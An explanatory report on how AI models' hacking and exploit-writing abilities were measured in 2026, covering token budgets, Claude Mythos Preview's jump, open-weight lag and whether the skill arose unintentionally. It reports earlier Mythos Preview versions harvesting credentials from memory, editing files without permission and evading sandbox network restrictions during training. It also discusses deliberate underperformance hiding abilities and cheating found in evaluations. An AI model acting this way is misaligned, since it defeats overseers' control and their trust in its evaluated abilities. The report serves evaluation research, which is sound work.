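Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured how the token budget affects a model's time horizon on hacking tasks. The study used 291 tasks and involved ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

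That increase is log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) = 1.76 doublings. Lyptus estimated that hacking horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so five times the tokens gave the same gain as about 10 months of progress, with no change to the model. If a tester had used the smaller budget for one model and the larger budget for its successor, the successor would have appeared about 10 months ahead even if the two were equally capable.

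AISI and the security company Irregular found that newer models benefit more from larger token budgets (AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). Many older models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

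AISI's success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If going from 10 million tokens to 20 million adds 4 percentage points, the next 4 points take another 20 million tokens and the 4 after that take another 40 million. Gains from extra tokens are therefore fairly predictable but increasingly expensive. An attempt still cost only about $10 on average with the limit of 50 million tokens.

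AISI has also measured models' progress through a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* plots the average number of steps each model completed against the tokens it used. Models completed more steps as their token budgets grew, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps, was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI made fewer attempts beyond 10 million tokens for several models, so the results beyond that point are less certain.

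These results may not apply to every kind of work. AISI cites METR results suggesting that very large budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks. AISI also could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolding, which included a tool that condensed the record of earlier work so that a model could continue for longer.

### What a test can establish

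A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and its actual ability can be much higher. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That difference is large enough to change a decision about whether the model is safe to release.

Testing a model with too few attempts can also hide an ability. If a model's true success rate on a task is 2%, it will fail five attempts in a row 90% of the time. An evaluator would probably record the task as beyond the model, but an attacker who made 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

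Testers can never rule out that a larger budget would bring more successes, but they can check whether results have levelled off. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is very high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again when most of the extra spending goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. A test that stops while the cost is still falling has stopped too early. AISI also wants testers to publish the limits they set, so that readers can tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a restrictive test.

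Even a generous test covers only the model as it was when tested. People can further train a model whose weights are public, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this could remove its built-in safeguards. Cai and colleagues' results with 60 worked solutions show that a small amount of well-chosen material, combined with reinforcement learning, can extend what a model can do. A developer that releases a model's weights therefore needs to consider what others could train it to do with few resources.

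The lower bound applies only to the tasks in the test. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. Completing the attack proves that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network, but not that it could attack a well-protected one. Even a score that understates what a model can do in the simulation can therefore overstate what it would achieve outside it.

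All this assumes that the model is trying to succeed. If it deliberately did badly, extra tokens and attempts might reveal nothing. Reinforcement learning might not help either, because a model that failed every attempt on purpose would leave no successes to reward. Training on worked solutions would be a better way to look for an ability that a model was hiding, because it doesn't depend on the model succeeding first, but it requires correct solutions, which testers may lack for the hardest tasks.

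## How large the 2026 jump in exploit writing was

Claude Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than any earlier model. The best overall estimate puts it about seven months ahead of trend when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. It is less clear whether it was also much better at finding flaws, because companies began spending far more to look for them that month.

### Anthropic's own tests

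Anthropic mostly compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its model from February. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since fixed them. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

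The 181 successes were against a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. This made the target easier than a real browser, so the successes are not 181 ways to take over a Firefox user's machine.

The ninetyfold increase also exaggerates how much the model improved, for the same reason as in the arithmetic tests on GPT-3. An exploit works only if every step works. Suppose each model made 300 attempts and an exploit takes ten equally hard steps. Opus 4.6, with two successes, would then have gotten each step right 61% of the time, and Mythos Preview, with 181 successes, 95% of the time. The error rate per step would have fallen by a factor of about eight, which is still a very large improvement for one model generation.

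Another of Anthropic's tests gave partial credit. The company ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data) in about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. Mild crashes roughly doubled, and Mythos Preview gained full control, which Opus 4.6 never did, at about one in 700 entry points.

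Carlini and colleagues also report that after several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network but had not managed to exploit any of them. It did better with known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. From a list of 100, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Some of this success may have come from memory, because in a few cases the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit the flaw.

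The costs were low by the standards of professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A search of the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000. One of the Linux exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. These prices affect how many people could use the ability, but they help little in measuring the jump because Anthropic did not publish what the same work cost with Opus 4.6.

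### The same flaws for every company's models

Opus 4.6 was a weak starting point for the comparison, because at least one competing model was already better at writing exploits. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested models from several companies on 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model received a description and an input that triggers it, then had two hours to make the program run unauthorized code and prove it by retrieving a secret string. Another AI agent checked that the model had used the intended flaw rather than an easier one.

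The last column below divides the estimated cost of all 898 attempts by the number that succeeded.

| Model | Working exploits | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | about $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | about $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | about $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | about $680 |

Mythos Preview wrote ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6 but only about three times as many as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March. Much of the jump in Anthropic's own figures therefore reflected Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. GPT-5.5, released in April like Mythos Preview, came fairly close to it and exploited more of the Linux flaws (22 compared with 12).

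Some of the low scores may not reflect low ability. Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer than Opus 4.6, wrote only seven exploits, but it stopped after an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed. The main results come from programs with their standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero.

Mythos Preview stands out much more when defences are on. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8 with every protection left in place. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. The models received the developers' fix for each flaw and had 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use. Automatic checks recorded which of 16 milestones each model achieved, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker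 chooses.

Mythos Preview reached the last milestone on 18 of the 41 flaws. Under the same conditions, none of the eight publicly available models reached it on any. GPT-5.5 reached it on one flaw when run in OpenAI's own agent software. The public models usually reached the faulty code and could often cause a crash, but could rarely turn the crash into something useful to an attacker.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is 157 to 120 without defences and 18 to at most 1 with them. Each defence adds steps that all have to work, which magnifies the difference. The results with defences are more relevant to attacks on an up-to-date browser, but they are a poor guide to how far apart the two models were in underlying skill.

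### Simulated attacks and time horizons

AISI, which is independent of the developers, also found a large gain. In its hacking exercises, a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI described this result as continued improvement and saw a more significant advance in its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

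AISI reported in May that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models reliably. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later checkpoint also completed a second simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before, so this is better evidence that the checkpoint had improved.

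These simulations have no active defenders, give the model access to the network from the start, and are built with a path to the goal, which a real network may not have.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also substantially exceeded the trend in AISI's time horizons for hacking, measured at an 80% success rate. They were above even the faster trend that AISI had estimated in February, with a doubling time of 4.7 months instead of 8. Leaving out any single model moved that estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate does depend on the token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

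It is much harder to say how far above trend the new models were. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, so both were at or near the test's ceiling. The task lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest.

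AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so some successes may reflect shortcuts rather than the skill the test was meant to measure.

For comparison, AISI calculated the doubling time for METR's broader software tasks as 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. One model can't change a fitted trend much, but this effect is small for a model that clearly broke the trend in hacking.

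### Seven months ahead of trend

The best estimate of the overall size of the jump comes from Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, which merges about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale. Most of them test exploiting, and one tests only defence. Epoch AI adapted the method from its general capabilities index, which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then adjusts these numbers until they reproduce the known scores as closely as possible:

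expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The method estimates everything together, so the models don't all need to have been tested on the same benchmarks.

The formula also shows why easy tests can hide a jump. Suppose two models have abilities of 165 and 170, and s is 0.2. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, they should score 95% and 98%, which look almost the same. On one with a difficulty of 170, they should score 27% and 50%.

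Some people initially concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests then in use. Some had also tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found a clear gap once it had results for the later version on harder tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on each benchmark, since some tasks are impossible. For example, Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the ExploitGym flaws are exploitable. Epoch AI used 65%, or about 584 flaws, which raised Mythos Preview's score for its 157 successes from 17% to 27%. Using other plausible maximum scores hardly changed the result. A bigger weakness is that many scores come from the developers' own reports.

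On the Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

An interval from 3 to 13 months allows for very different jumps. At the low end, Mythos Preview was only as far ahead of the trend as GPT-5.5 probably was. Given AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, it would complete tasks 1.6 times as long as the trend predicted. At the high end, more than a year of extra progress arrived at once, and the tasks would be nearly 7 times as long as predicted.

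The interval makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview was on trend. It overlaps the interval for GPT-5.5, but this is weak evidence that the two models were equal, because Mythos Preview did better in most of the direct comparisons on harder tests.

The jump seems to have been larger in hacking than in general ability. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's general index. Anthropic's version of that index showed about six months of progress in two months. The most likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's version includes more programming and agent tasks.

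### The case for a smaller jump in finding flaws

Finding flaws is harder to measure than exploiting them, because all the good tests of flaw-finding are too easy for the newest models. The most striking evidence of a jump is that 21 major organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 flaws using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month.

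But spending on the search for vulnerabilities surged at the same time. Anthropic gave companies up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and OpenAI began a similar effort. A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many vulnerabilities as before, so if spending rose fourfold, the models were finding slightly fewer per dollar than the earlier methods had. Without figures for spending before and after April, we can't tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from more searching.

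Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Still, anyone can run a cheap model many times, so a weaker model with a large budget might have found some of the same flaws.

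Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also suggest a smaller jump. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised several false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its developers had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left for even a much better model to find.

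Anthropic's crash test comes closer to measuring the search for flaws, because it counts any crash as a success. In June, Mythos Preview triggered a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, in 61.5%. On a set of long hacking scenarios from Irregular, which require complete attacks, the two models scored 29.2% and 16.6%. The relative gap between the models is much larger when the task includes exploiting the flaw.

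Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is. A model that can write an exploit can prove that the flaw is real, which saves the people checking its reports a lot of time. Anthropic's contractors gave the same severity rating as the model for 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. Users had more mixed experiences. Palo Alto Networks saw a false alarm rate of about 30% across the models it used, and XBOW, which tests software for weaknesses, found that Mythos Preview sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

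So the jump in finding flaws could have been anything from small to quite large. The size of the jump in exploiting them isn't uncertain in this way, because the benchmarks give every model the same flaws and similar limits on effort.

### Progress after April

The next models improved on the April results, but by much less. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which scored 36.7% on Irregular's long scenarios, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28%, so OpenAI had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on this test.

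Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rates the model only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Irregular also gave it 197 challenges on real, current software and devices with their normal defences. Nobody had planted flaws in these targets or knew whether an attack was possible. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 19 challenges and found several zero-days. However, GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities, and each success cost about the same or slightly more with the newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol still struggled to attack well-protected targets and to keep long operations coherent.

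In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly reported that the best American models reached the last ExploitBench milestone on an average of 20 of 41 flaws, hardly more than Mythos Preview's 18 in May (CAISI, 2026). On the 32-step network attack, they averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. By then, four publicly released models had completed the attack at least once, so the ability was no longer limited to one company that restricted access to it.

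By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171 on the Cyber-ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They give these scores for earlier models:

| Model | Released | Cyber-ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it. The time by which open-weight models lag behind the best closed models is therefore roughly how long defenders have before anyone can use a comparable ability without restrictions.

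AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on the separate hacking exercises, but only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on the simulated network attack. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

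Both of those closed models came out before the April jump, so AISI warned that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. As an early indication, the joint assessment in July found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts but did not reach the last ExploitBench milestone on any of the 41 flaws. With credit for partial progress, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Open-weight models were clearly improving at exploit writing, although a count of finished exploits would not have shown it.

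In October, Mantell and Stewart put open-weight models' lag in cyber ability at 6 to 7 months. The best open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3, had a Cyber-ECI score of 160, above GPT-5.4's but five points below Mythos Preview's. The lag in general ability was shorter, at about four months for the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

An open-weight model can do serious damage without matching Mythos Preview. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which GLM-5.3 attacked six recent versions of Firefox, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced a working attack on each version for about $1,000, without human help. The attacks could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a web page. This goes further than the Firefox test without a sandbox that Opus 4.6 had nearly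 always failed. However, GLM-5.3 did not have to find the flaws itself, and the same approach failed against Chrome.

### A single jump or a faster trend

In May, AISI left open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Cyber-ECI scores since then allow a rough check. In June, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about four months further ahead of trend than GPT-5.5. Their scores differ by three points, so the old trend rose by about 0.75 points a month. The best score in October, about five and a half months after Mythos Preview, can then be compared with the predictions of three accounts.

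| What happened after April | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Progress fell back to the old trend line | about 164 |
| Progress resumed at the old pace from Mythos Preview's level | about 169 |
| Progress continued at the pace between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview | more than 200 |

The actual score was 171. This favours a single step up in April, which later models have kept, followed by progress at the old pace or a little faster. The small gains of GPT-5.6 Sol and the slow rise on ExploitBench also fit this account. The check is crude because the old pace is calculated from rounded figures and some of the October scores come from only a few tests. An error of a few points could make the new pace look clearly faster than the old one, but it would be too small to support the idea that April's pace had become normal.

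The trend had probably sped up before the jump, since AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time without any data from Mythos Preview. The jump also involved more than one company. If GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead of trend and Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead, OpenAI achieved a little under half of Mythos Preview's lead in the same month.

There is only weak evidence of a second jump in exploit writing in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index, five points above the previous record and more than the trend predicted. The evidence is weak because the index measures general ability, which had diverged from hacking ability in Mythos Preview.

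## Whether the hacking ability was unintended

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a by-product of better coding, reasoning and autonomy. Carlini and colleagues write that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have it. If that is the whole explanation, a dangerous skill jumped by about seven months without anyone aiming for it. Results from Anthropic's later models make it credible that ordinary training could produce much of such a gain, but they also suggest that something more may have helped the Mythos models write exploits.

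### What "explicitly" leaves open

The claim is about what Anthropic was trying to do, and we can infer little from it about what the training contained. Suppose a company trains a model to repair security flaws. The training program tests each repair by checking whether an input that used to crash the software still does. The model may learn to write such inputs itself, because they help it test its repairs, but writing them is also the first step in an attack. The company could still accurately say that it had never explicitly trained the model to attack anything.

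The claim would be harder to defend if hacking exercises were scattered among thousands of programming tasks, though a company that saw them as ordinary programming practice might still make it. The model may also never have practised on security tasks and only read about hacking in its pretraining text. Its exploit writing would then be plainly unintended, which is much less clear if it had practised on exercises.

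### How repairing code resembles attacking it

When Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, nearly everything it had to do was also part of ordinary programming.

The model first had to read code it had not written. Anthropic had it rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely the file was to contain interesting flaws, then started with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. Programmers make similar judgements when they look for the cause of a bug in a large project.

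The model then had to predict what the code would do in a situation its programmers had not considered. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, with the number 65,535 meaning "no slice yet". But the program numbers the slices from 0 with a counter that can reach 65,535 or higher. If someone makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535, and the program treats unassigned places as part of that slice. It then writes data where it shouldn't and crashes. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so this never happens by accident. Careful programmers ask what happens when any counter reaches its limit.

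Next, the model could test its guess by making such a video and running the program on it, using a debugger if necessary. Developers track down bugs the same way. Trial and error works particularly well for flaws of this kind because a standard tool detects memory errors automatically, so the model quickly gets feedback on whether its guess was right.

Writing an exploit also takes persistence. One of Mythos Preview's attacks on a web browser combined four vulnerabilities. Practice on long programming tasks should help a model become more persistent, since these tasks require it to keep track of its progress, notice its mistakes and try something else.

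The last stage of an attack overlaps less with ordinary programming. Turning a crash into control over a program often means arranging the computer's memory in ways that ordinary software never needs. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Anthropic's tests suggest that earlier models lacked this last stage. In the Firefox test, almost every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier and weaker model, seemed to recognise those two as the most promising but could not make use of them. It scored higher when Anthropic removed them, apparently because it then explored the other flaws more thoroughly. Anthropic bases this explanation on only a few transcripts, but it fits the company's remark in March that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Coding skill had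 already carried over into finding flaws, and the abrupt change in April was in writing exploits.

### Security training before Mythos Preview

Anthropic had deliberately worked on its models' security skills the year before. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes the hacking skills of earlier models as by-products of building generally useful assistants. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the company assigned a small team of researchers to improve the model's ability to find and patch flaws and to test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware.

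Scores rose on tests where attacking skills help as well as defensive ones. With ten attempts at each challenge in Cybench, a set taken from hacking competitions, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, while Sonnet 3.7, released about seven months earlier, solved 35.9%. Sonnet 4.5 with one attempt per challenge also did better than Opus 4.1 with ten, although Opus 4.1 is more expensive and was released only two months earlier. The security work probably contributed, but Sonnet 4.5 was also a better model in general, and Anthropic gives no scores for a version trained without that work.

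If Anthropic kept this training in later models, Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws was partly intended. Its exploit writing could still have been unintended, because the team had left advanced exploitation out. But the two skills are hard to separate in training, because a model that gets better at triggering flaws also learns part of what an exploit requires.

### Attempts to keep coding skill and hold back hacking

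After Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to separate coding ability from hacking ability. According to the technology site ITPro, the company worked to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training. The Decoder describes these efforts as experimental. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the AI commentator Zvi, the model was considerably better than Opus 4.6 at coding but about the same at hacking.

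The training's apparent success may reflect a change in the model's behavior more than in its ability. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 wrote fewer exploits than Opus 4.6 but also gave up early, so its lower score could reflect either less skill or less persistence. Testers could find out which by training the model on a few worked exploits, since an ability it still had would probably show up almost immediately.

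Anthropic made a stronger statement about its next two Opus models than about Mythos Preview. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Avoiding these tasks rules out more than not explicitly training for an ability.

Opus 5 is therefore the closest thing to a test of the by-product explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in July, compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The last column below shows Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 as a share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

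| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws triggered in open-source programs | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Complete exploits in V8, part of Chrome | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Complete exploits in the Firefox test (250 attempts) | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| Nine of Irregular's long hacking scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| Open-source programs fully controlled (about 830 targets) | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

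Opus 5 was practically as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. It was clearly worse at exploiting them, but it wrote about 50 times as many V8 exploits as Opus 4.8 and six times as many in the Firefox test. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Opus 5 and found it about as capable as the Mythos models at attacking simulated networks. The checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 8 of 10 attempts. If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, general improvement alone can produce a very large jump in hacking ability.

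Two features of Opus 5's training make this less conclusive. The model learned partly from text written by other models, and if the Mythos models wrote any of it, some of their skill may have carried over. Its training data also run to May 2026, a month after Anthropic published detailed descriptions of exploits by Mythos Preview. Neither seems likely to explain most of the gain, but both could have helped Opus 5 even though nobody trained it on security tasks.

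General ability alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 stayed ahead at exploits, since Opus 5 matched or beat it on many tests outside security. Security training is one possible reason. Another is that Mythos 5 has some general strength that ordinary tests don't capture. Anthropic found signs of this in biology, where the two models scored similarly on automated tests but other evidence indicated that Mythos 5 was stronger.

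How much hacking skill a model picks up as a by-product of training also depends on how capable it is overall. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model in Anthropic's range, produced no complete V8 exploits. Anthropic describes whatever hacking skill it has as a likely result of its general capabilities. The same kind of training can evidently leave one model almost unable to write exploits and make another nearly as good as the best.

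### The conjecture that Anthropic trained for hacking

Some outside observers suspect that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on security tasks for Mythos Preview, and that this caused most of the gain. This is conjecture, since they have no inside information, but hacking would suit such training extremely well. Checking whether an attack worked is far easier than inventing one, and a program can do it. Models can also practise on an enormous amount of free software. Anthropic had already built isolated environments for training models to program, as well as hacking tests for its safety work, and could have turned these into training tasks with little effort.

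Mythos Preview's uneven gains also fit this explanation. The model improved most at hacking, a good deal at programming, and less in many other areas. Earlier jumps in competition mathematics and programming came after companies trained specifically for them, so a sharp gain in one skill is a reasonable sign of targeted training.

It is not a reliable sign, however, because a small gain on each step makes a large difference to a long task, as in the arithmetic tests on GPT-3. Exploits involve many steps, and the usual tests count only complete ones, so exploit writing could jump well ahead of other skills without any special training. The rise from 22 to 131 Firefox exploits between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is a good example, if Anthropic did keep security tasks out of the training of both models.

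This conjecture also requires Anthropic's statement to be false, or true only on a narrow reading of "explicitly". The conjecture may still be partly right, because security training could have added to a large general gain, as Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 would suggest.

### The conjecture that the model practised on its own training environment

Mythos Preview may instead have learned to hack by cheating during training. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model works in a sandbox with limited permissions and little or no internet access. If getting around a restriction earns reward, training makes the model more likely to do it again. Hacking would then be an instrumental ability, like using ramps in hide-and-seek.

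Some evidence supports the starting point. In internal use, earlier versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials, edited files they had no permission to edit, and used a tool meant only for editing files to run commands. Anthropic reports seeing loosely similar reward hacking during training, and it changed the training several times to discourage such behaviour.

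Even rare cheating can add up over a long training run. Anthropic reported that in about 0.01% of training episodes, Mythos Preview got around network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut. If there were 100 million episodes, it would have done so 10,000 times. Developers may also fix each weakness they notice, which would force the model to find new ones and give it more varied practice. But the rate alone doesn't show how hard the restrictions were to get around, or how many of the successes earned reward.

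Some people who discussed this idea objected that rewarding a break-in may make a model more eager to try without making it more skilful. They added that sandboxes offer a narrow range of targets, and that finding a password left in memory is little preparation for attacking a browser. Others thought the hacking ability needed no explanation, because hacking and programming use nearly the same skills. It is also unclear why the cheating stayed rare if it earned reward, though developers could have held the rate down by continually closing gaps.

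Opus 5 provides some evidence against this explanation. In Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, in fewer than 0.01% of cases, yet it was much worse at writing exploits. But behaviour in use is only a rough guide to what happened in training, and Mythos 5 may have had far more training attempts to learn from. Practice of this kind may have contributed, but there is no good reason to think it was the main cause.

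### What similar gains at OpenAI show

OpenAI's models improved at hacking at about the same time. On a set of expert-level exercises from AISI, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time and Opus 4.7 48.6%.

According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI reasoned that if hacking ability is emerging as a by-product of general progress, further gains could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* dropped the "if" and presented the by-product explanation as AISI's finding. AISI measured what the models could do, which can't by itself show how they learned it.

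Both companies were working hard on coding, so if better coding leads to better hacking, we would expect gains at both. But both had also begun to train for security. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) describes that model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It scored 77.6% on OpenAI's hacking challenges, up from 67.4% for its predecessor. Its score on Terminal-Bench, a general test of working at a command line, rose even more, from 64.0% to 77.3%. So although OpenAI openly trained for part of the hacking skill, the scores don't show how much that training added.

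OpenAI's models from late 2025 are better evidence for by-product learning because, if OpenAI's later statement is correct, they came before that direct training to find flaws. They may still have had other kinds of security training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reports three sharp jumps in a row on one of the company's hacking tests, starting with GPT-5-Codex, and links such jumps to general improvements in its models.

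OpenAI also expected hacking ability to keep rising. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model might reach the "High" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Anthropic had written two months earlier that progress in this area could become quite fast. Neither company predicted the jump in exploit writing that came in April, but both had considered a sharp rise in hacking ability likely enough to prepare for.

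### Evidence that could settle the question

The simplest evidence would be a description of the training tasks, which Anthropic could give without publishing the tasks themselves. It could state what share involved security, whether any rewarded the model for causing a crash or completing an exploit, and whether the work on Sonnet 4.5 continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public and private datasets and text generated by other models.

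Scores at successive checkpoints would show when the ability appeared. A rise in exploit writing alongside general programming would support the by-product explanation. A sudden rise when security tasks entered the training would point to those tasks instead, and a rise after successful break-ins would suggest that the model had practised on its sandboxes. The two checkpoints that AISI tested differed noticeably in hacking ability, so late training mattered, but without a record of the training between them, two checkpoints aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

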